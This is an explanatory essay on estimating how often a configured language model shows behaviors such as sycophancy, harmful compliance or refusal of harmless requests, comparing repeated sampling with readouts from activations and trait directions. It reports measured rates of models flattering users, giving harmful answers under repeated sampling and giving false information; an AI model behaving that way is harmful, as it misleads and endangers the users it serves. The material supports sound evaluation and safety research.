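# Forecasting a configured language model's behavior from its activations instead of sampling its outputs

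## The behavior rate of a configured model, and how sampling estimates it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Before putting a model to use, developers configure it by writing standing instructions, attaching tools, choosing how much randomness goes into its word choice, and sometimes training it further. The configured model will flatter some users or refuse some harmless requests, and developers want to know the rate of such behavior before their users encounter it.

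The usual way to estimate a configured model's behavior rate is to let the model write many answers and count how many show the behavior. An alternative is to predict the rate from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it processes the instructions and before it writes anything. This would be quicker if it worked, but checking the predictions would still require counting answers.

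### How a model reads a prompt and writes an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write it for an answer $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $X$ as

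$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls greedy sampling.

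A deployed model reads the operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, before the user's messages. A chat template adds fixed markers that separate the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. The *configuration* is everything the operator fixes before users arrive: weights, system prompt, tools, chat template and decoding settings. The *context* is the exact text the model has read when it begins an answer, including the system prompt and any conversation so far. Thechat template and decoding settings are part of the configuration because they matter for forecasting. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains predictors of a model's answers from its reading of the prompt, and lists the decoding rule, the chat template and the cap on answer length among the things those predictors are specific to.

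The network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token from the vectors of the layer below. These vectors are the *activations*. In Qwen3.5-9B, the open model that He and Jiralerspong mainly studied, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A step called attention lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The activations over a system prompt are therefore the same whatever the user types next, and one reading of them can serve every conversation that starts with that prompt.

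A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, a phase called *prefill*. According to *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), the model looks up a starting vector for each token, computes from it the queries, keys and values that attention uses, and stores the keys and values of every layer in memory. Engineers call this store the KV cache. The model then writes its answer in a phase called *decoding*, producing one token per pass, and each pass reads the cache and adds to it. Serving systems often keep the cache of a popular system prompt and reuse it for each new request, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls prefix caching. A readout of prompt activations needs only the prefill, whereas a complete answer also needs a decoding pass for every token, so a readout could save the computation spent on decoding.

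Woo and colleagues point out that two models with different weights produce different, incompatible caches from the same prompt. This suggests that extra training may disrupt a readout even if the system prompt is unchanged.

### The context rate and the configuration rate

A *rollout* is one complete output that the decoding program generates from a context. A *judge* (a rule, a person or another model) decides whether the rollout shows the behavior. Write $h(x; c) = 1$ if the judge finds the behavior in rollout $x$ from context $c$, and $0$ otherwise. The *context rate* is the probability of a positive verdict:

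$$r(c) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[h(x; c) = 1\right]$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to harmful outputs and calls the quantity "query-risk".

Context rates often fall between 0 and 1. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, drew 10 answers per prompt from four models that reason in writing before they answer, on six behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy. Depending on the model and behavior, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced both outcomes among the 10 answers. These shares probably understate how many contexts have rates between 0 and 1, since a context with a true rate of 0.05 yields ten negatives about 60% of the time.

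To measure much rarer outputs, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no trick wording. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples, so judging from one answer per request may lead to the wrong conclusion about which model is safer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern with 100 answers per combination of model, prompt and temperature. Every model failed some of the time, even with the prompt and settings held constant.

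An operator usually cares about more than one context. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs $u$ that the configuration will meet in use, where an input is a user message or a whole conversation so far, and let $c(u)$ be the context that results when the chat template joins $u$ to the system prompt. The *configuration rate* is the average

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\left[r(c(u))\right]$$

$R$ depends on chance in two ways, because users send different inputs and the decoding program makes different random draws on the same input. A configuration rate of 1% could mean that every input carries a 1% risk, or that one input in a hundred triggers the behavior every time. The two cases call for different remedies and different sampling plans, though the overall count looks the same in both.

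Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So the rate for one phrasing is a poor estimate of the rate in deployment.

### What the activations settle, and what they leave open

Once the model has read a context, everything it computes next depends on the weights, the stored cache, the probabilities it has already computed for the first token, and the tokens that the decoding program draws. The configuration includes the weights and the decoding rule, so the internal state at the end of the context determines the distribution over answers and, given a judge, the context rate. There is therefore some function $g$ for which $r(c) = g(\text{state}(c))$ holds exactly.

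*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights and runs for any finite number of ordinary steps. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same vector. The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, and the paper names rounding to coarse number formats as one way to make two prompts' vectors identical. Still, for practical purposes, a single vector at the end of the prompt identifies the entire prompt.

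The rate may still be hard to compute from that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering the prompt needs the vectors at all positions of a layer. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work, although that vector contains the information. Computing the context rate exactly is harder still, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the answers that show the behavior, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of just 100 tokens. Forecasting the context rate is thus a problem of computation. Sampling avoids the full sum by estimating it from a few random answers. A *readout* is any function that turns activations into a score or a forecast. Using one to forecast the rate assumes that some function that takes little compute comes close to $g$.

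A very good shortcut may not always exist. Kortukov and colleagues show two answers by a DeepSeek model to the same request, one beginning "Okay, so I need to" and the other "Alright, so I need to". The model went on to comply in 70% of continuations from the first sentence of one answer, but in only 40% from the first sentence of the other. A forecast at prompt time has to average correctly over all such forks, though it need not predict which opening the decoding program will draw. Most of these forks lie many computing steps ahead.

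A model's activations fix its output distribution, but the same context can produce slightly different activations depending on server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines traced much of the unpredictability of commercial models to this effect.

The configuration rate, by contrast, also depends on which messages users send. At the end of the system prompt, the weights and the stored state determine what the model would do with every possible message, but they contain no information about which messages will arrive. Suppose a shopping assistant endorses a bad purchase 30% of the time when a customer asks for reassurance, and never otherwise. If 1% of customers ask for reassurance, the configuration rate is 0.003. If the same assistant moves to a luxury site where 20%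 ask, the rate is 0.06, twenty times as high, although every activation over the system prompt is unchanged. Better readouts can't supply the missing information, which has to come from usage logs or from assumptions about users. A forecast from the system prompt alone implicitly relies on the assumption that future inputs will resemble those behind its training data.

### Estimating a rate by counting

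Sampling needs no theory of the model's internals. The procedure is:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from $D$, or from the best available imitation of it.
2. Build the context for each input and generate $K$ rollouts from it, using the decoding settings of the deployment.
3. Have the judge label each rollout.
4. Divide the number of positive labels by $nK$.

For a single context ($n = 1$), the fraction of positive rollouts $\hat r$ has the true rate $r$ as its average, and its typical error is the binomial standard error

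$$\text{SE}(\hat r) = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{K}}$$

Take 10 rollouts from a context with a true rate of 0.5. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/10} \approx 0.16$. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the sampled fraction and the truth, is 0.12. The fraction comes out at exactly 0.5 only a quarter of the time, and about a third of the time it is 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. Ten times as many rollouts cut these errors by a factor of about three:

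| True rate | Standard error, 10 rollouts | Mean absolute error, 10 rollouts | Standard error, 100 rollouts | Mean absolute error, 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

Since $r$ is unknown in practice, a simple way to approximate a 95% interval is to put $\hat r$ into the formula and report $\hat r \pm 1.96$ standard errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this method on simulated evaluations and found it too optimistic for small samples. With 100 data points, its intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when there are zero events, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. They recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward one half, or a simple Bayesian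 interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes/no data. For 5 events in 10 rollouts, the Wilson interval runs from 0.24 to 0.76, so $r$ is still very uncertain after 10 rollouts.

With many inputs, both kinds of chance contribute to the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an evaluation score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of answers. In the notation used here,

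$$\text{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(r) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the spread of context rates across inputs. More rollouts per input shrink only the second term. More inputs shrink both.

In Miller's worked example, context rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(r) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)] = 1/6$. Compared with one rollout per input, two rollouts reduce the variance of the estimate by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of rollouts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

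If inputs are plentiful, the formula implies that the best way to estimate a configuration rate is to use each rollout on a fresh input. With a budget of 1,000 rollouts and rates spread as in Miller's case, the standard error is 0.016 for 1,000 inputs with one rollout each, and 0.032 for 100 inputs with 10 rollouts each. An analyst who treats the rollouts from the 100-input design as independent will report 0.016, half the actual standard error. Miller warns against this kind of pooling.

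Repeated rollouts are useful for comparing two configurations on the same inputs, such as an old and a new system prompt. An input that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between inputs cancels in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variation between inputs and the randomness of answers across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, and found that the randomness of answers is typically larger in such paired comparisons. In one comparison of two training runs on a set of coding tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the randomness of answers. Wang's data are mostly about correct answers to test questions, and it is less clear whether the same pattern holds for sycophancy or deception.

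Lowering the temperature reduces randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the configuration whose rate is being measured. In one of his examples, a true/false test whose average score is 2/3 at normal temperature scores 3/4 at temperature zero. In a starker case from Angell and colleagues, greedy answers made models look nearly harmless when they were not.

The two-part split is a simplification. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds terms for prompt wording and for how wording, temperature and choice of model interact with particular items. An evaluation with one fixed wording can't measure any of that variation, so its error bars will be too narrow for claims about prompts in general.

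### When the judge makes mistakes

All of the above takes the judge's labels as correct. Human labeling is slow, so the judge is usually another language model, and it errs in two ways. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of rollouts with the behavior that it flags, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of rollouts without the behavior that it passes. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the judge will flag a fraction

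$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both solve this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1 - \hat q_0)}$$

The two error rates come from a smaller set of rollouts that both people and the judge have labeled. Correcting for these errors removes a bias from the raw count, whereas adding more rollouts only makes the count more precise. Lee and colleagues show that the raw count overestimates the true rate when it is low and underestimates it when it is high. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the switch occurs at a true rate of 0.75.

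Judge errors distort the estimated rate most when the behavior is rare. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the behavior's true rate is 0.001, the judge flags about 1.1% of rollouts. That is eleven times too many, and more than nine in ten of the flags are false. In principle the correction formula recovers 0.001. But if the specificity estimate rests on 1,000 human-labeled negatives, its standard error is about 0.003, which becomes an error of about 0.0035 in the corrected rate, more than three times the rate itself. At such rates it makes more sense to have people check every flagged rollout than to correct the total afterwards, although this still leaves out the events the judge missed.

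Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but people will disagree about what counts as behavior like flattery. The definition can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes its failure rates under three nested definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts answers that fail to refuse or are gibberish. Each definition yields a different rate for the same rollouts, so a rate is incomplete unless it is reported with its judge.

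### When the count is zero

Safety tests often end with no events at all. The natural summary is that the model does not show the behavior, and it is wrong. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent trials produce no event with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the largest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

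This is the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

With 0 events in 3,000 trials, the upper 95% bound on the behavior rate is 0.001. A service that handles a million requests a day could have a rate just under that bound and produce close to 1,000 events daily.

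*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviewed, lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

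The source of the trials determines which rate the bound applies to. If all 3,000 rollouts start from one context, the bound limits only that context's rate. If they start from 3,000 inputs drawn from real use, it limits the configuration rate. With 300 inputs and 10 rollouts each, the trials are not independent. If the behavior is concentrated in a few inputs that trigger it every time, ten rollouts of an input provide little more information than one, and the safe bound is $3/300$, or 1%. A weak judge also loosens the bound. If it catches only half of the events, the bound for 0 flags in 3,000 trials rises to 0.002.

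Measuring a rare rate takes far more rollouts than bounding it. Estimating a rate $p$ with a standard error of $p/10$ requires roughly $100/p$ rollouts, or 100,000 for a rate of 0.001. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing from a distribution in which the event is common and then reweighting the samples.

### Sampled rates as the labels for activation forecasts

Researchers can't observe the true context rate directly, so they train and test activation readouts against sampled frequencies. Kortukov and colleagues labeled each point in a model's reasoning with the fraction of 10 continuations that showed the behavior. The researchers He and Jiralerspong forecast the answer's average activation and scored their forecasts against means over 4 rollouts, or 16 in one experiment. Sampling error therefore affects the forecasts' scores.

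Let $f(c)$ be a forecast and $\hat r(c)$ the label from $K$ rollouts. The label equals the true rate plus noise that averages to zero. If the forecast made no use of the rollouts behind the label, the expected squared error separates into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - \hat r)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f - r)^2\right] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{K}$$

The second part, sampling noise in the labels, remains even with a perfect forecast. It also caps $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that a forecast explains. In Miller's case of evenly spread rates, the cap is $K/(K+2)$, which is 0.33 for one rollout per context, 0.67 for four and 0.83 for ten. A forecast with an $R^2$ of 0.75 against ten-rollout labels of this kind is therefore better than that figure suggests. When most contexts have rates near 0 or 1, there is less noise and the cap is higher.

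For squared error, the average of $\hat r(1-\hat r)/(K-1)$ over contexts is an unbiased estimate of the sampling noise's contribution. Subtracting it from the measured error gives an estimate of the real forecasting error. This needs at least two rollouts per context.

Mean absolute error is harder to interpret because it does not separate into forecasting error and sampling noise. With ten rollouts, a forecast equal to the true rate has an expected error of 0.12 when that rate is 0.5, and up to about 0.13 at other rates. Kortukov and colleagues report absolute errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice behaviors and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form ones such as refusal. An error of 0.3 includes at least 0.17 of forecasting error, while an error of 0.1 could come entirely from sampling noise. A wrong forecast can also have a lower expected error than a correct one: if the true rate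 is 0.05, a forecast of zero has an expected error of 0.050 against ten-rollout labels, compared with 0.060 for a forecast of 0.05.

Sampling noise also affects yes/no scores. Kortukov and colleagues also checked whether the forecast and the label fall on the same side of 0.5, and found agreement of 64% to 91%. When the true rate is 0.6, a label from ten rollouts lands above 0.5 only 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast would agree with the label only that often.

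Noise in the training labels does less harm, because a regression over many contexts averages it out. With 100,000 training prompts, He and Jiralerspong raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 2 to 16, and the $R^2$ of their neural-network forecast rose only from 0.847 to 0.870. Adding prompts improved the forecast more. It is therefore sensible to train on many contexts with few rollouts each, and to test with many rollouts per context. Even this stops working for rare behaviors. At a true rate of 0.001, a ten-rollout label is zero 99 times in 100, so scoring against such labels can hardly distinguish a forecast of 0.001 from a forecast of zero.

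## Scoring a system prompt by its projection onto trait directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a readout that needs some sample answers to set up but no training, so it doesn't have to learn from sampled rates. The method finds a direction in a model's activation space along which a trait such as sycophancy varies. A new system prompt's score for the trait is how far the activations over that prompt lie along the direction. The paper calls the direction a persona vector; *trait direction* is the more general term.

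Other groups soon used the same method. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) to 53. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built it into a tool for people who design their own chatbots. The tool takes a draft system prompt and charts the chatbot's predicted personality before anyone has talked to it.

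### Building the direction

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reuse Chen and colleagues' pipeline and set out its steps. The examples here come from *Neural Transparency*.

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. For empathy, one prompt of a pair asks for compassion and close listening, and the other asks for detachment and facts only.
2. The same model writes forty questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
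3. The target model, whose behavior is to be forecast, answers the questions under each system prompt.
4. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. An answer to an encouraging prompt stays in the set only if it scores above 50, and an answer to a discouraging prompt only if it scores below 50.
5. For each remaining answer, a program averages the activations over the answer's tokens, layer by layer. It then averages over the answers in each group and subtracts.

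If $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over answer $x$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two groups of answers, the trait direction is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Karny and colleagues generated 400 answers per trait this way. They preferred the simpler method because a trained probe would need far more data.

The filter in step 4 removes answers in which the model didn't follow its instructions, so the direction comes only from cases where the instructions worked. The share of answers removed is a sampled estimate of how often the model doesn't follow its instructions, which would be useful for forecasting, but the method does not use it.

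The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups, such as vocabulary or sentence length. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, warn that a direction from contrasting prompts may mostly reflect wording. They worked with individual features that a second network extracts from the activations, and retested five personality features after rewriting all the example texts. Each still separated high-trait from low-trait texts, but the neuroticism feature did so less well. It had fired on 274 more high-trait than low-trait texts out of 500, but on only 151 more after the rewriting. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, address the problem by finding the main ways in which activations vary over emotionally neutral text and removing those components from their directions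 for emotions such as calm or desperation.

### From the direction to a score

The next step is to choose a layer. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses one near the middle of the network, where earlier work found steering most effective. Karny and colleagues tried every layer on a set of test prompts and kept the one whose scores best matched the trait level specified in each prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, this was layer 20.

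The score is then the projection of one activation vector onto the direction. Let $a$ be the activation at the last token of the system prompt. Then

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $a \cdot v$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$.

Take a toy model with three numbers per activation. Suppose the empathetic answers average $(4, 1, 2)$ and the unempathetic ones $(1, 1, -2)$. The direction is their difference, $v = (3, 0, 4)$, with length 5. A new system prompt whose last token has the activation $a = (2, 7, 1)$ gets the score

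$$s = \frac{2 \cdot 3 + 7 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 4}{5} = 2$$

The 7 contributes nothing to the score because the two groups of answers did not differ in that coordinate. Later layers may still use the 7 to compute what the model writes.

Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so Karny and colleagues rescaled them. They had another model write 50 system prompts per trait, meant to express the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score they could obtain, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest score in the toy model is 4, the new prompt's raw score of 2 becomes $2/4 = 0.5$, and the chart shows the chatbot as 50% empathetic.

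The rescaling treats zero as the neutral point, which the formula does not justify. In the toy model, the average empathetic answer projects to 4 and the average unempathetic answer to $-1$, so the halfway point is 1.5. A prompt with a raw score of 0.6 is closer to the unempathetic answers, yet the chart would label it mildly empathetic. The size of a projection can also be misleading. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked an owl-related trait through ten generations of models and found projections of 11.8 to 14.3 along the trait direction. Sham directions, built by splitting neutral text in half, could give projections nearly as large, with a 95th percentile between 9.1 and 13.0. A score therefore needs to be compared with scores on sham directions before its sign or size can be interpreted.

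The method builds the direction from averages over finished answers but computes the score from a single token before the answer begins. It therefore works only if the model's state at that token already resembles its states while answering. Sofroniew and colleagues report some support for this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the strength of an emotion direction just before the answer predicts its strength during the answer. This result relates activations to later activations and doesn't test whether they predict how a judge would rate the answer.

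### How well the projection tracks judged answers

Chen and colleagues correlated the projection at the last prompt token with how strongly a judge later found the trait in the answer. The correlation is strong across all their prompts together, but weaker within one kind of prompt, such as prompts that all encourage the trait.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of the prompts encourage a trait and half discourage it. The encouraging prompts have an average projection of 2, and their answers have an average trait level of 80 out of 100. For the discouraging prompts, the averages are $-2$ and 10. Within each half, projection and trait level are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 15. The pooled correlation is still 0.82. It comes entirely from the difference between encouraging and discouraging prompts, which anyone could tell apart by reading them.

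Operators need the correlation within one kind of prompt when they are choosing between two drafts of a friendly system prompt, or when they worry that an innocent-looking instruction to "be supportive" will produce flattery. The correlation pooled across kinds of prompt is of little use in either case.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar pattern. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B play six economic games under five altruistic instructions, five selfish ones, or none. Altruistic instructions raised both the answers' altruism ratings and their projections onto an altruism direction. But selfish instructions and no instructions gave largely similar ratings and projections. Either the model is selfish by default, as Sun and Zhang suggest, or selfishness does not lie at the opposite end of the altruism direction. They averaged the projections over finished answers,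 so the results do not test a forecast.

The second possibility would undermine any score that puts a trait and its opposite at two ends of one scale. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one model, each with extra training toward a different trait. Traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. But Feng and colleagues found that the directions for opposed personality traits, such as outgoing and solitary, are roughly opposite. Their method makes this likely, because a prompt that suppresses outgoingness is close to one that asks for solitude.

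### What the Neural Transparency validation measured

Karny and colleagues scored eight trait dimensions. To validate the scores, they asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to write three-sentence system prompts that would express a trait at a given level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores the requested level explained:

| Trait dimension | $R^2$ between requested level and score |
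|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The $R^2$ values are probably a little too high, because the same prompts were also used to select the layer. Karny and colleagues attribute the weak result for hallucination to the difficulty of producing it on demand. They add that refusals may have left fewer usable answers for the safety-related traits.

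The scores also responded to features of the prompt that have little to do with personality. Shorter prompts got scores of larger magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this explanation is puzzling because the score comes from one token. Zhang and colleagues found that some trait features peak at the ends of text sequences, which may explain the punctuation effect. If the model combines the meaning of a sentence at its end, a prompt without a final full stop may score differently. The validation covers short, tidy prompts, whereas a commercial system prompt can run to several pages of rules and tool descriptions.

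A more basic problem is that the validation compared the score with the trait level Haiku had been asked to write into the prompt, not with the model's answers. A high $R^2$ shows that the activations contain what the prompt requests, which a reader can get from the text. The follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), used the larger Llama-3.1-8B and reported an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 on all six of its traits, again measured against the requested level. Three people who read a sample of the prompts and guessed the level reached 0.88.

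A model may not do what a prompt requests even when the prompt's trait score is high. For example, a safety-trained model's activations may reflect a request for toxicity without the model producing toxic answers. Its toxicity score would then be high even though its rate of toxic answers was close to zero.

The same gap affects the 2025 user study. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. Their guesses correlated with the scores on all fifteen traits that could be analyzed, but on eleven of them the average guess differed significantly from the average score. People expected more empathy, honesty and humor than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. *Neural Transparency* concludes that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

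That conclusion holds only if the scores accurately reflect behavior, which the study did not check, and if the two scales share a unit. For example, a guess of 8 out of 10 for empathy conflicts with a score of 0.5 only if half of the most extreme score means half as much empathy in the answers. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings may have made the guesses look too extreme. One participant's experience does support the scores. The chart showed that honesty had low priority despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

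People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who did not, averaging 5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale. But they revised their prompts no more often, and their chatbots ended up similar to the other group's. Nobody has measured how well the chart predicts behavior, so the added trust is a doubtful benefit.

The 2026 study by Karny and colleagues had 246 participants and again used the scores as the standard. Without a chart, participants' ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people can't infer a model's internal state from its words, but one would expect the same result if the scores poorly reflected the answers people were reading. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, though its empathy score was negative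 on every turn. The kind of judge used to estimate behavior rates might well have agreed with the participant, since the replies did read as supportive.

### Why the score is not a probability

A rescaled score of 0.5 means that a prompt scored half as high as the most extreme prompt in a reference set. Using a different reference set would change the score even if the chatbot stayed the same. The projection formula does not relate the score to the share of rollouts that show the behavior.

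Experiments with *steering* show how irregular the connection can be. Steering adds a multiple of the trait direction to the activations while the model writes. Feng and colleagues steered a model along several directions and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 100:

| Trait | No steering | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
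| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The first unit of movement along each trait's direction raises the judged intensity of carelessness by 81 points, self-interest by 5 and dependability by almost nothing. Feng and colleagues attribute the two small increases to training, which had already made the model dependable and resistant to selfishness. The scores rate how strongly a trait shows under an artificial intervention and don't measure how often it appears, but they show that equal distances along different directions can have very different effects on answers.

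For a single trait in a single model, a higher score at best indicates a higher rate of the trait in the model's outputs. The score would then rank system prompts correctly without giving their rates. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 could correspond to rates of 0.001 and 0.002, or of 0.3 and 0.9. Converting scores into probabilities requires calibrating them against rates sampled from the same model.

Even the ranking could fail if the meaning of a direction depends on the system prompt. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. Under the default assistant persona, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to a request for a phishing email, but under an evil persona it responds strongly to the phishing request. The same reading therefore reflects different preferences under different system prompts, while a score meant to compare system prompts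 would need to mean the same thing under all of them.

### Tests against what models do

Several studies from 2026 connect such directions to behavior, mostly by steering. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models along directions for risk-taking and measured the effect on two personality questionnaires and two gambling tasks, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon. They read the outcomes from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, which avoids sampling noise, and compared each effect with the effect of steering along random directions.

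Five of their methods built the direction from descriptions of a personality, one of them using Chen and colleagues' recipe. Across models and tasks, the effect of these five methods on how the models gambled did not clearly exceed that of random directions in any of 40 tests. On the questionnaires, the models described themselves as bolder, and the effect clearly exceeded that of random directions in 31 of 40 tests. Directions built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behavior in all 16 tests, but kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task.

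This result removes one reason to expect a useful readout but does not rule one out, because a direction that fails to change behavior could still correlate with it. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises the same doubt, that such directions may encode only the wording that expresses a trait. This doubt matters more when predicting the actions of an agent that spends money or runs code than when predicting politeness or flattery, which consist of wording.

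In Sun and Zhang's games, steering affected the model's words and actions differently. When they steered along an altruism direction in a game about making amends for a loss, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the money offered rose by only 50%. In a game about restoring trust, steering toward forgiveness led the judge to rate the model's answers as more forgiving, even though its choices became less forgiving. A projection that matches a judge's ratings of the text may therefore still mispredict what the model does.

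The evidence from Sofroniew and colleagues is more favorable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities by how strongly the model preferred them. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the projection of its activations onto emotion directions as it processed the activity's name. The projection onto "blissful" correlated with the preference ranking at 0.71, and the projection onto "hostile" at $-0.74$. These are among the strongest correlations for the 171 emotions, but with 64 activities, chance alone would rarely produce correlations that high. Steering along the directions also shifted the model's choices. So a projection taken from the prompt can help predict what a model will choose, at least for simple choices between two named options.

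*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studied 20 system prompts and 17 models. Prompts that substantially changed the activations at more layers tended to have larger effects on behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The number of affected layers indicates how much behavior changes, but not which trait changes.

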